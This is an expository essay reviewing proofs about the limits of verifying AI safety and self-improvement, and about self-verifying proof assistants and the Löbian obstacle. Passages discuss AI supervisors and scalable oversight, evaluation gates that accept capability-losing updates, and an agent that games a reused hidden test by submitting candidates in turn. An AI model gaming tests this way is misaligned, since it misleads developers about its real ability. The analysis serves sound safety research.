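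These results cover an institution only if its decisions follow an algorithm, because the proof treats a perfect institution as a computable procedure and then applies the halting theorem. The proof cannot settle whether a court or a scientific community is computable in this sense. This matters little in practice, since no court or scientific body tries to judge all possible programs.

*No Institution Can Be the Final Judge* also reports that if the claims fall into k groups, and each role covers claims from only one group, then full coverage requires at least k roles. This follows directly from the one-group restriction, so the minimum no longer applies if a role can cover two groups.

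An outside judge can have a real advantage, but only because it has more resources. Suppose that every program under review must stop within a million steps, and that the question is what it outputs on one input. A judge with enough extra time can run each program to the end and report the result. The program d cannot refute this judge, because d would have to run the judge within its own million steps. The diagonal argument excludes a judge small enough to run inside the programs it reviews with some steps left over. If the million-step programs also include that judge, an outside evaluator with more time can do what no inside one can. But this argument concerns computing time, which the NEMS theorem does not measure. An evaluator with fewer resources than the system it examines would be at a disadvantage.

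### Self-reports, interpretability and capability

The essay concludes that an AI's report that it is aligned is not evidence of alignment, because any system can produce the same words. Such a report is not a total certification, but it is still evidence if aligned models are more likely to make it than misaligned ones.

For example, suppose that half of a group of models are aligned, and that 95% of the aligned models and 80% of the others report being aligned. About 54% of the models that make this report are aligned, so the report raises the probability of alignment from 50% to 54%. If training leads every model to make the same report, the probability stays at 50%. The strength of a self-report as evidence therefore depends on how developers train models and on what the models gain by making the report. Answering those questions requires experiments, and the theorem has no bearing on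 them.

The conclusion about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has similar problems. The essay counts any method that asks a model to explain itself as self-certification and infers that interpretability tools cannot be complete. It is true that no tool can be right about every behavioural property of every program. But researchers often study a model's weights and internal activity from outside, without asking the model anything. Spivack accepts in *Scaling Doesn’t Fix the Self-Model Problem* that the barrier does not apply to such external analysis.

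That essay adds another theorem, which it calls representational incompleteness. Let s(a, b) be a table with a row for each a and a column for each b, and let f be a function that changes every value. Define d(a) = f(s(a, a)). Then d is not a row of the table. If it were row e, we would have s(e, e) = d(e) = f(s(e, e)), but f changes every value. Georg Cantor used this argument in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

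Spivack concludes that a model's representation of itself always omits some content. The theorem shows only that the table omits the function d. To represent the behaviour of a particular model m, the table needs a row giving m's output for each input, and the argument does not rule out that row.

The theorem does not apply when f adds 1 to the results of partial functions, because an undefined result stays undefined and f must change every entry. For example, let the table be Mathlib's universal function, and let d(a) be the result of running program a on its own code, plus 1. This d is computable, so it has a code e and is in the table. There is no contradiction, because running e on e never finishes and so gives no value to add 1 to.

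Both essays argue that greater capability does not remove the barrier, and *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* adds that the barrier becomes tighter. The barrier does remain for total certifiers, but the theorem doesn't show that it tightens, because it has no measure of capability and its conclusion does not come in degrees. For certifiers that may abstain, correct coverage can keep growing, though it will never be complete. If a sound certifier returns "don't know" for a program that someone later proves safe, its designers can add the new proof method, or at least that single answer, to the next version.

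### Spivack's own limits and the state of review

*No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* ends with a list that rules out several of the strongest readings of its theorem. Spivack writes that the theorem does not make AI safety impossible or alignment research futile, and that formal specification of bounded properties can be productive. He also exempts trivial properties and "intensional" ones, which depend on how a system works inside and not only on what it does. The exemption for intensional properties is more important than Spivack suggests, because these properties can guarantee behaviour. The checker K in the earlier example read only a program's output commands, and from them correctly concluded that the program would never output 1.

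The papers' abstracts include similar warnings in notes headed "Trust boundary". In the upgrade paper's abstract, the note ties the barrier to anti-decider closure and diagonal capability and describes the comparisons with evolution as informal. The abstract also describes broader analogies with institutions as interpretations, not theorem statements. The diversity essay, by contrast, describes the separation of powers as "theorem-mandated". In the abstract of Paper 33, on self-awareness, Spivack notes that some classes of claims about oneself do allow total internal certification. In a note to Paper 51, on self-description, Spivack makes the machine-checked claims conditional on the kernel, the version of the Lean tools and the cited source files, and calls the physical and philosophical readings "interpretive bridges".

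Spivack publishes the papers and Lean archives on Zenodo, which does not peer-review the work it hosts. Searches for the theorem names found only his own pages and copies of his abstracts, with no peer review or independent criticism. He says all the Lean source is public, so anyone can check the proofs with Lean's kernel and list the axioms they use. A successful check would confirm the proofs, but not that an actual AI system satisfies their premises.

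## Arguments that the safety of advanced AI cannot be verified

Spivack checked his theorem in Lean, but most authors who argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI prove their theorems on paper. Their readers have to judge both whether the proofs are correct and whether the theorems apply to real AI systems. A machine check could answer only the first question.

Alfonseca and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in 2021. They took the reduction showing that "never outputs 1" is undecidable, replaced the output 1 with a harmful action, and concluded that no procedure can always tell whether a program will do harm. Later papers extend this argument to finite machines, to systems that modify themselves and to AI supervisors.

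### A general case against verification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of an AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". A complete certifier approves every safe system, and a tractable one runs in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. He counts a system as an AGI if it is Turing-complete (able to run any program) and can modify itself without restriction.

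One argument combines Rice's theorem with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial behavioural property. The argument then holds that any formal theory that can describe an AGI contains Peano arithmetic, so it leaves some truths unproved, including truths about safety. For example, a program could search for a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory and do harm if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the program is safe, but the theory cannot prove this. Both premises are correct. They show that every verification method fails to certify some safe programs, but not that it fails to certify the program a developer wants to use.

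### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking every finite case does not avoid the two theorems, even though real computers are finite. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with specified relations among them, such as a set of computers and a list of which ones are connected. Sentences about these structures may use "and", "or", "not", "every object" and "some object".

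The theorem states that if the language has at least one relation between pairs of objects, no program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

The proof turns each Turing machine M into a sentence φ, which is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts. The sentence combines four requirements:

1. The objects form a line with a first and a last member. They serve both as moments in time and as cells of M's tape.
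2. At the first moment, M is in its starting state and the tape holds its input.
3. The machine's state, position and tape at each later moment follow by M's rules from those at the moment before.
4. At some moment M is in its halting state, and until then it has stayed within the line.

If M halts, a long enough line has room for the whole run, so φ is true there. Conversely, if φ is true in some finite line, M's rules lead from the first moment to the halting moment in finitely many steps, so M halts. This second argument needs a finite line, because in an infinite one the halting moment might come after every moment M reaches from the start.

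The negation of φ is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. Suppose a program could list all sentences true in every finite structure. We could run it alongside M until M halted or the negation of φ appeared on the list. This would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. But the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every sentence, and a developer needs to prove only one safety condition. Many sentences about all finite structures have easy proofs. For example, every finite line with at least one object has a last object, although the natural numbers form an infinite line without one. The theorem also applies only when there is no upper limit on the size of the structures. If no structure may have more than a million objects, and structures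 that differ only in the names of their objects count as the same, there are finitely many cases, and a program could in principle check them all.

### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues make the opposing case in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). According to Gumbau Mezquita, they propose restricting AI systems to finite machines that always halt, because a checker can in principle test everything such a machine does.

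Halting alone would not make every property decidable, so it matters that their proposal also limits the inputs to a finite range.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed finite machine, but argues that an AGI needs a guarantee for whatever configuration its self-modification produces next, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies again. This argument works only if the system can acquire unlimited hardware. If all its versions must fit into m bits of storage, they have at most 2ᵐ states between them. A check that covers all of these states and all permitted inputs also covers every possible self-modification.

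His second reply, about the computation that verification requires, is stronger. A machine with only 1,000 bits of storage has about 10³⁰¹ states, so checking them all is infeasible. He adds that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. He infers that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no verification method faster than exponential time. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, so slower methods that still beat exponential time remain possible.

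Such results describe the worst cases in a family of problems of increasing size. A developer who designs a system to have a simple safety proof doesn't need to search its states. Melo and colleagues are right that restricting the machine makes its safety decidable, but for a machine of realistic size the assurance has to come from a proof rather than from a search of its states.

### Systems that modify themselves

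Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by an update rule, a computable function that turns the code of one version into the code of the next. If two programs behave alike, their successors must behave alike too. A program counts as safe if it has a given safety property. His theorem assumes that the program that never produces output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor have the same status, safe or unsafe.

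The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property that a program agrees with its successor. This property depends only on the program's behaviour, and it is nontrivial because the silent program has it and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it. It is therefore undecidable.

From this he concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe, and that lasting certification is possible only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. He calls this dichotomy an immediate consequence of the theorem, but it does not follow, and a small example shows that it is false.

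Let a program be safe if it outputs an even number on every input. The update rule produces a new program that does the following on input n:

1. Run the current version on 0 and call the result a.
2. If a leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, output 1.
3. Otherwise, run the current version on n, add 4 to the result and output the sum.

This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions. The silent program has a silent successor, because step 1 never finishes. The program that always outputs 2 is safe, but its successor always outputs 1.

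If we now start with the program that always outputs 0, the next version always outputs 4, and version t always outputs 4t. The behaviour changes at every update, yet a one-line induction proves that every version is safe. We can also predict the next step from any safe version by running it on 0 and checking the remainder. The run must finish because a safe version always produces an output.

The theorem covers all programs, including those for which nobody can tell whether step 1 will finish, but the dichotomy covers only programs already known to be safe, and that knowledge can remove the difficulty. The difficulty also disappears in Gumbau Mezquita's own example of an update rule, where a program is safe if it produces an output on every input, and the update makes it produce no output on any input except 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe"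 is correct.

For some update rules, knowing that the current version is safe is not enough to predict whether its successor will be. Suppose that a program is safe if it halts on input 0, and that its successor runs it on 0 and then on 1 before halting. The successor is safe only if the current version also halts on 1, which no algorithm can decide in general. A correct corollary would therefore be that, for some update rules, no algorithm can always predict whether the successor is safe. A machine check would have rejected the step from the theorem to the dichotomy.

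A more realistic system can use a filter to keep an invariant, like the agent whose messages could not exceed 1,000 characters. If no update can alter the filter, every version of the system has the property that the filter enforces. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted updates, though he thinks this would sacrifice some self-improvement. If he insisted that a truly general system must be able to turn itself into any program, including an unsafe one, then no general system could keep an invariant, by definition, and the dichotomy would give developers no reason to think that they need such a system.

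### AI systems that supervise each other

Developers might use one AI system to supervise another, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that the supervisor's own reliability would be equally hard to certify. In his view, a supervisor that can judge everything a Turing-complete system might do must also be Turing-complete, and he assumes that it modifies itself under the kind of update rule described above. A further supervisor would have the same problem, so the last one in any chain would remain uncertified. He applies this argument to research on scalable oversight, which aims to let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, for example by having two AI systems debate each other.

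The regress depends on supervisors modifying themselves, but designers can use a supervisor that doesn't. The kernel of a proof assistant is a fixed program, and it can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself. Gumbau Mezquita considers only one kind of weaker supervisor, which observes a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. He correctly proves that for any such set, some program behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. A verifier that reads code or checks proofs does not have this limitation.

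Machine-checking the regress argument would confirm only that its conclusion follows if every supervisor modifies itself. It would not show whether developers have to build supervisors that way, which is the part in doubt.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. A rulebook is checkable if every program it covers has a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can verify in finite time. He shows that, for all three rules he considers, a checkable rulebook covering exactly the permitted programs and another covering exactly the forbidden ones cannot both exist, unless the gatekeeper judges only the first T steps.

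| Rule | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm every safe program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes |

A violation of the first rule is easy to confirm, because the gatekeeper can run the program up to the forbidden action. The rule about answering requests is harder. For any program M, a program that runs M before it answers breaks the rule exactly when M runs forever. Another program could respond to request number n by running M for n steps, then answering if M is still running and looping forever if M has halted. It keeps the rule exactly when M runs forever. Certificates for all violations, or for all cases of compliance, would therefore let us confirm that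 a program never halts. Together with running the program, this would solve the halting problem.

As an example, Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program performs a forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, and the conjecture is unproven, so nobody can currently certify the program as safe.

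He also shows that any n-bit rulebook that never misclassifies a program omits a permitted program of about n bits. A time limit makes all the rules decidable, but a checker that is always right must run for almost the whole limit on at least one program. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs and some self-referential ones suggest that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs and is not typical.

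The methods are standard, so a machine check would remove little doubt. A more important question is whether a gatekeeper has to admit every safe program, and Pérez-Acle argues that it doesn't. A company that refuses to run the Goldbach program, for example, probably loses nothing. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it has a duty to admit and no forbidden ones.

### Approving improvements

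In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automated gate can decide which updates to an AI agent are improvements. Unlike most work on this subject, theirs comes with a Lean formalization of the three main theorems.

In the basic version of the theorem, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Suppose the current agent scores 0. By the recursion theorem, someone can write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a candidate that is no better or rejects an improvement. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

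The second theorem concerns a search procedure that only has to return one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. This is still impossible in general, even if the procedure can read the code that generates the list. The generator can propose one candidate that succeeds only if the search does not choose it, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current agent. A gate that flips coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time can do no more than a deterministic one, because a deterministic program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and give the more likely answer.

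The third theorem is positive. If designers limit the running time of each candidate, the number of proposals and the time for generating each proposal, a program can try every proposal and will find an improvement whenever there is one, as measured within the time limit.

A further result shows how this guarantee can mislead, using an example with four tasks and a gate that counts only the tasks an agent solves within the time limit.

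| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The gate accepts both updates because its count rises from 0 to 2, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at all falls from 4 to 2. This can happen even if none of these versions has any information about the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss. Anyone can confirm this result by counting, though it is not one of the three theorems in the Lean formalization, and it may matter more to developers than the impossibility theorems do.

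The machine check doesn't settle how much the impossibility theorems matter for real gates, because the theorems are about a gate that must be right about all programs. Moser and colleagues describe them as worst-case results and do not claim that useful gates are impossible. For example, a gate can require a proof with every update, which keeps out all false improvements but also rejects infinitely many real ones. The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a human.

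### Certifying general intelligence

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of computing resources. One corollary states that no agent can contain a procedure that correctly decides, for every agent within the budget, whether that agent is an AGI. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement schemes based on self-certification are "ill-posed". Like Spivack's theorem, the corollary does not rule out an agent that correctly judges itself or its next version.

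The proof also has a gap, because it applies Rice's theorem, which is about all programs, to agents with limited resources. The proof of Rice's theorem builds a program that runs another program for as long as necessary, which an agent with fixed resources cannot do. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a limited number of steps, a certifier with enough time can run an agent on every task and calculate its performance exactly. Moser and colleagues prove a result of this kind for agents that interact with an environment, assuming finitely many actions and observations, limits on time and computation, and rational probabilities and rewards. A correct certifier can exist in such a setting, contrary to Majumdar's theorem.

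The theorem might still hold for some infinite families of tasks, but it would need a different proof. Trying to check the original proof in Lean would probably have exposed the gap, since Mathlib's version of Rice's theorem requires a certifier for the codes of all partial recursive functions. Majumdar models an AI as an agent with limited resources, which is more realistic than treating it as an arbitrary program but means that Rice's theorem does not apply directly.

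### Better search and wider permissions

In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) asks what has changed when an agent starts to pass more checks. The agent may have become better at finding solutions that the checker would always have accepted, or a change in the checker or the agent's permissions may have made new solutions acceptable. Lu does not argue that verification is impossible.

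In his main example, an agent repairs small programs that combine 4 or 8 yes-or-no inputs through a tree of logic gates. Every gate starts as AND, and the agent may change some of them to OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). The old permissions let the agent change only the bottom row of gates, while the new ones let it change any gate. With 8 inputs, the old permissions allow 81 different functions and the new ones 2,187.

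Under the new permissions, an agent that tries candidates blindly needs 1,094 calls to the verifier on average. If the verifier returns an input that the failed candidate got wrong, the agent can skip other candidates that fail on it, and the average falls to 10.42. Both methods eventually find all 2,187 functions, so the feedback shortens the search without changing what the agent can achieve.

Wider permissions do change this. Suppose a function is true when all inputs in the first half are 1 or all inputs in the second half are 1. If the first half is all 1s and the second half is all 0s, the correct output is 1. But under the old permissions the top gate must be AND, and one of its inputs comes from gates that receive only 0s. AND, OR and XOR all output 0 when their inputs are all 0, so the top gate outputs 0 too. No search method can therefore find a correct program under the old permissions.

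Lu specifies in an appendix how much of the work his executable and formal checks cover. Readers need to know this because the claims have different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Feedback greatly reduces the number of verifier calls | Exhaustive runs with 4 and 8 inputs |
| The old permissions exclude the function described above | Proof for every size of tree |
| Some checks with more rounds of proposal and challenge cover tasks that no reliable check with fewer rounds can | Proof that depends on an unproved assumption in complexity theory |
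| The checker accepts only correct solutions | Assumption in the general framework, which users must justify for each checker |
| A better test score means better performance in use | Assumption that needs outside evidence |

A machine check can confirm the proofs in the second and third rows, but not the assumptions in the last two. Lu notes that an AI judge can be confidently wrong, and that agreement among repeated runs of the same judge does not make it reliable.

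He also gives an example in which a hidden test misleads developers. Suppose the test is one task chosen at random from N tasks, and an agent prepares N candidates that can each solve a different task. Each candidate has a 1 in N chance of passing. But if developers use the same test for every candidate, the agent can submit them one after another and is certain to get one accepted, even though that candidate can solve only one of the N tasks.

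## Proof assistants that verify themselves

Lu's framework assumes that the checker accepts only correct solutions, and users must justify this for each checker. For proof assistants, researchers have proved much of this assumption in machine-checked theorems. A kernel is well suited to this because it is short and the rules of its logic specify exactly what it should accept. In several projects, the verified kernel and the prover that verifies it implement the same logic, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what the proofs can establish.

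### HOL Light in HOL Light

The kernel of HOL Light is about 400 lines of OCaml code. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this code.

Higher-order logic (HOL) starts from two types, `bool` for the two truth values and `ind` for individuals. For any two types, there is also a type of functions from one to the other. An axiom of infinity makes `ind` infinite. One way to prove such a logic consistent is to build a model, which assigns a set to every type so that all the axioms are true and every rule preserves truth. No false statement can then have a proof.

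HOL cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but Harrison proved two results that come close:

- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent.

In the model for the first result, `ind` has one member and `bool` has two. There are four functions from `bool` to `bool`, 16 functions from those four to `bool`, and so on. Every type is finite, so the whole model fits inside any infinite set, and full HOL has infinite sets.

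With the axiom of infinity, `ind` is at least as large as the set of natural numbers. The functions from `ind` to `bool` form a larger set, the functions from that set to `bool` form a still larger one, and so on. HOL has each of these sets but cannot prove that a single set is larger than all of them. Axiom I provides such a set by stating that there is a size ι, larger than the set of natural numbers, such that 2^κ is below ι for every size κ below ι. Ordinary set theory proves that such a size exists, so the axiom is uncontroversial.

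Neither result contradicts Gödel. The first is about a theory weaker than HOL. The second uses a theory stronger than HOL, and that theory can't prove its own consistency either. Neither result should reassure someone who doubts that infinite sets make sense, but Harrison was mainly worried about programming errors. Almost all the known implementation bugs in HOL systems involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity.

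For example, a function might ignore its input, a truth value x, and return a different variable that is also named x but has an unspecified type α. If a user replaces α with `bool`, the two variables become identical, and the function returns its input unless the kernel renames one of them first. The kernel's code for this renaming is intricate, and Harrison proved that his model of it works.

The model left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and some features of OCaml. One of those features, a known weakness, let programs change the characters of an existing string, so the kernel could not fully protect the names inside its data.

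A bug in HOL Light could also have let through a faulty proof of HOL Light's correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would appear in exactly this proof. He added that a tool by Steven Obua could export the proof to Isabelle, whose code is very different.

### From the kernel to machine code

*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) ext
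ends Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions. The team worked in HOL4 and also produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a programming language that formally defines what every program does.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish soundness from consistency. Their soundness theorem states that whatever the kernel's rules derive in a theory is true in every model of that theory. The theorem holds even for an inconsistent theory, because such a theory has no models and so every statement is trivially true in all of them. HOL can therefore prove this theorem about itself without proving its own consistency. Kumar and colleagues compare the theorem to the standard textbook proof, inside set theory, that the rules of first-order logic are sound.

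The consistency proofs require a model. For HOL without the axiom of infinity, the proof constructs one from finite sets. For full HOL, the theorem has as a hypothesis that a model of set theory with an infinite set exists. Harrison had declared his assumption as an axiom, so a list of axioms would show his assumption but not this hypothesis.

They also proved that definitions never introduce a contradiction, because any model of the old theory extends to a model of the new one. For a new type, this depends on requiring the user to first prove that the type will have at least one member. They wrote the kernel as functions in HOL4 and proved that these functions follow the logic's rules. An automatic tool then translated the functions into CakeML, with a proof that each translation behaves like the original.

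Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) built on earlier work to produce Candle, a usable clone of HOL Light. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic, and the proof covers the machine code that the processor runs.

According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the theorem is about output on a special channel that only the kernel controls, and this is what "exports" means here. By default, this output appears on the same screen as ordinary output, so a user's program could print something that looks like a theorem. A reader who doesn't trust the user would have to send the special channel to a separate file.

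Candle's proof depends on HOL4, which is itself unverified. Kumar and colleagues suggested replaying the correctness proof in the verified prover, which would bring it closer to true self-verification than any earlier system. A broken prover might still accept a faulty proof about itself, but they point out, as Harrison does, that other programs can check the exported proofs.

### Rocq and Lean

In 2020, as part of the MetaCoq project, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues presented a type checker for most of Coq's logic that they had written and proved correct in Coq itself. In Coq, as in Lean, checking a proof means checking that an expression has a given type. They proved that their checker accepts only expressions that Coq's typing rules allow, and later that it accepts all of them.

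The proof assumes normalisation, which means that evaluating any well-typed expression eventually ends. The checker needs this because it compares types by evaluating them. Normalisation also implies consistency, because a proof of a falsehood from no axioms would evaluate to an expression in finished form, and no expression in finished form has a false statement as its type. Coq therefore cannot prove normalisation for its whole theory if that theory is consistent, so Sozeau and colleagues had to assume it.

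The same assumption is false for Lean. Broekhoff reproduces an expression, discovered by Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand, whose evaluation never ends, and notes that Lean's theory is among the theories affected. A correctness proof for a Lean kernel can still show that whatever the kernel accepts is well typed, as long as the proof allows for runs that don't finish.

As a step towards such a proof, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a kernel written in Lean. The kernel can check all of Mathlib, but takes 20% to 50% longer than the C++ kernel. The paper also reports first steps towards defining Lean's type theory in Lean and relating the kernel's functions to it. In January 2025, Broekhoff listed among the remaining stages a complete machine-checked version of the type theory and a soundness proof for the kernel.

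The last stage on Broekhoff's list is a machine-checked proof that Lean's theory is consistent, which would need an extra assumption if done in Lean. Carneiro's thesis showed that, for each number n, Lean can build a model of set theory with n inaccessible cardinals, so it can prove each of these set theories consistent. But the single statement that all of them are consistent implies that the type theory in the thesis is consistent, so that type theory, if consistent, cannot prove the statement.

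All these projects fall under one of the four meanings of self-verification, in which a system proves that its own code meets a specification. Most of them verify a new program that implements the prover's logic, rather than the code of the running prover.

| Project | Result | Main assumption | Program covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light, by Harrison | Every provable statement is true in a model | A larger infinity for full HOL, none without the axiom of infinity | A simplified model of HOL Light's own kernel |
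| HOL4, by Kumar and colleagues | The kernel derives only valid statements, and HOL with definitions is consistent | For the consistency of full HOL, a set theory with an infinite set | A new kernel for HOL |
| Candle | The machine code exports only valid statements | The formal model of the processor is accurate | A complete new prover for HOL |
| MetaCoq | The checker accepts exactly the well-typed expressions | Normalisation | A new checker for most of Coq's logic |
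| Lean4Lean | Correctness proof unfinished in January 2025 | Not yet settled | A new kernel for Lean |

Choosing a different logic can make the extra assumption unnecessary. Myreen and Jared Davis used HOL4 to verify Milawa, a prover with a weaker logic than HOL, down to machine code. HOL is strong enough to prove Milawa's logic sound without assuming any additional infinity.

### The Löbian obstacle

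A proof assistant can approve a new kernel that follows its existing rules without proving that those rules lead only to truths. An AI agent that acts on what it proves may need a stronger guarantee, because it has to conclude that its successor's actions will turn out well. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem blocks the most natural argument for that conclusion, a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

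Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T and performs an action only if T proves that the action will achieve a goal G. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule in the same theory. The successor will be faster or better informed, so the agent cannot predict which actions it will choose. For each action b, let A be the statement "if the successor performs b, then G is achieved". As before, □A means that T proves A.

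1. From the successor's code, T proves that if the successor performs b, then □A.
2. The agent wants to conclude A for every action b.
3. To get from □A to A, it needs the principle □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only if it already proves A.

The successor may be safe, but the agent can't infer this from the successor's rule because T lacks the necessary principle. The agent would therefore have to verify every possible action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

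Let T be a formal theory, and let T₁ be the stronger theory that adds to T every statement of the form "if T proves A, then A". An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. Let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extend T₂. An agent that starts in T₃ can approve a successor in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T. The chain stops there because the series has no theory weaker than T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested several partial ways to avoid this loss of strength.

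Fallenstein and Kumar built their partial solution in HOL4, building on the formalisation of HOL by Kumar and colleagues. Most of their work went into ensuring that a statement has the same meaning inside their model of HOL as outside it, especially if it contains user-defined constants. If the plus sign meant something else inside the model, proving a statement about it there would show nothing about ordinary addition.

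The large infinity that Fallenstein and Kumar assume justifies trust only in proofs that don't use it. If the successor relies on a large infinity too, the agent needs a model that contains one, which requires a still larger infinity. For systems that keep replacing themselves, Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume an infinite hierarchy of large infinities. Each step still requires an extra assumption, though one that many set theorists would accept.

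*Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, an online introduction, describes the need for ever stronger theories as an infinite regress. It also notes that Gödel's theorems do not apply directly to a language model, because a language model is not a theory with axioms, and that current alignment research does not rely on proof-based self-verification.

Löb's theorem can also help agents that reason in the same theory. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes FairBot, a program for a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. To see why, let A be "both FairBots cooperate". Peano arithmetic can verify from the programs'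 code that if A has a proof, both will find the proof they need and cooperate. It therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. Duclaux and colleagues have machine-checked cooperation of this kind in Lean 4.

Here □A → A is provable because finding a proof of A causes the programs to cooperate. A proof that a successor's action will achieve its goal usually does not cause that outcome.

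An agent could also use probabilities where it has no proof. Levine describes logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that prices mathematical statements as if they were shares and adjusts the prices as more proofs appear. The prices must not let any trader with a limited budget and an efficient strategy make unlimited profit. This gives an agent a degree of confidence in a statement about its successor before anyone has proved it. But the known method takes far too much computation for practical use.

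### Willard's self-verifying theories

Dan Willard avoided the second incompleteness theorem by weakening arithmetic. In a 2001 paper, he studied theories whose basic operations are subtraction and division rather than addition and multiplication. These theories can express "z is the product of x and y", but they cannot prove that any two numbers have a product.

Each of Willard's theories includes an axiom stating that the theory itself, this axiom included, is consistent, so the theory can prove its own consistency in one line. A fixed point makes the self-reference possible. If we added such an axiom to Peano arithmetic, the new theory would also prove its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. Willard proved, using reasoning from outside the theories, that his weaker theories remain consistent.

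Multiplication matters because joining two proofs produces a much larger code number. If two proofs have the codes 345 and 678, writing one after the other gives 345,678, which is larger than their product, 233,910. A theory that can't prove that products always exist generally can't prove that two proofs can always be joined. The usual proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem uses condition D2, which relies on joining proofs.

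Some of Willard's theories can prove that every two numbers have a sum, but they can establish their own consistency only for restricted kinds of proof, which may not use intermediate lemmas. A logician can rewrite an ordinary proof without lemmas, but the result may be so long that the theory cannot prove that the rewritten proof exists. Willard's theories that cannot prove that sums always exist can establish their consistency for ordinary proofs.

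These theories prove their own consistency, which is the first of the four meanings, but the grounds for trusting them come from Willard's argument outside the theories. They also do not solve the Löbian obstacle. Willard showed that they can prove only an approximation to the full principle "if A has a proof, then A".

### Artemov's argument about Peano arithmetic

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) leaves Peano arithmetic (PA) as it is and changes the formal statement of its consistency. Let C(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The usual consistency statement, Con(PA), is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)". Artemov replaces it with the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on.

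Artemov's reason is that PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain elements beyond the ordinary numbers. In some of these models, one of those elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it doesn't correspond to any actual proof. Con(PA) is false in such a model even if PA is consistent. He concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency, and that the series is closer to what David Hilbert meant when he asked for consistency proofs in the 1920s.

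If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) by a calculation. Artemov also asks for a uniform method of finding these proofs, one that PA can prove always works. His "selector proof" consists of a computable function s and a proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) is a proof of C(x) in PA.

A simple example uses a stronger theory, U, built in infinitely many stages. The first stage is PA, the second adds Con(PA), and each later stage adds the consistency statement of the one before it. U contains the axioms of every stage. Any proof in U uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage, and U has an axiom stating that this stage is consistent. The proof therefore does not end in 0 = 1. This method works for each proof in U, but if U is consistent, it cannot prove the single sentence Con(U).

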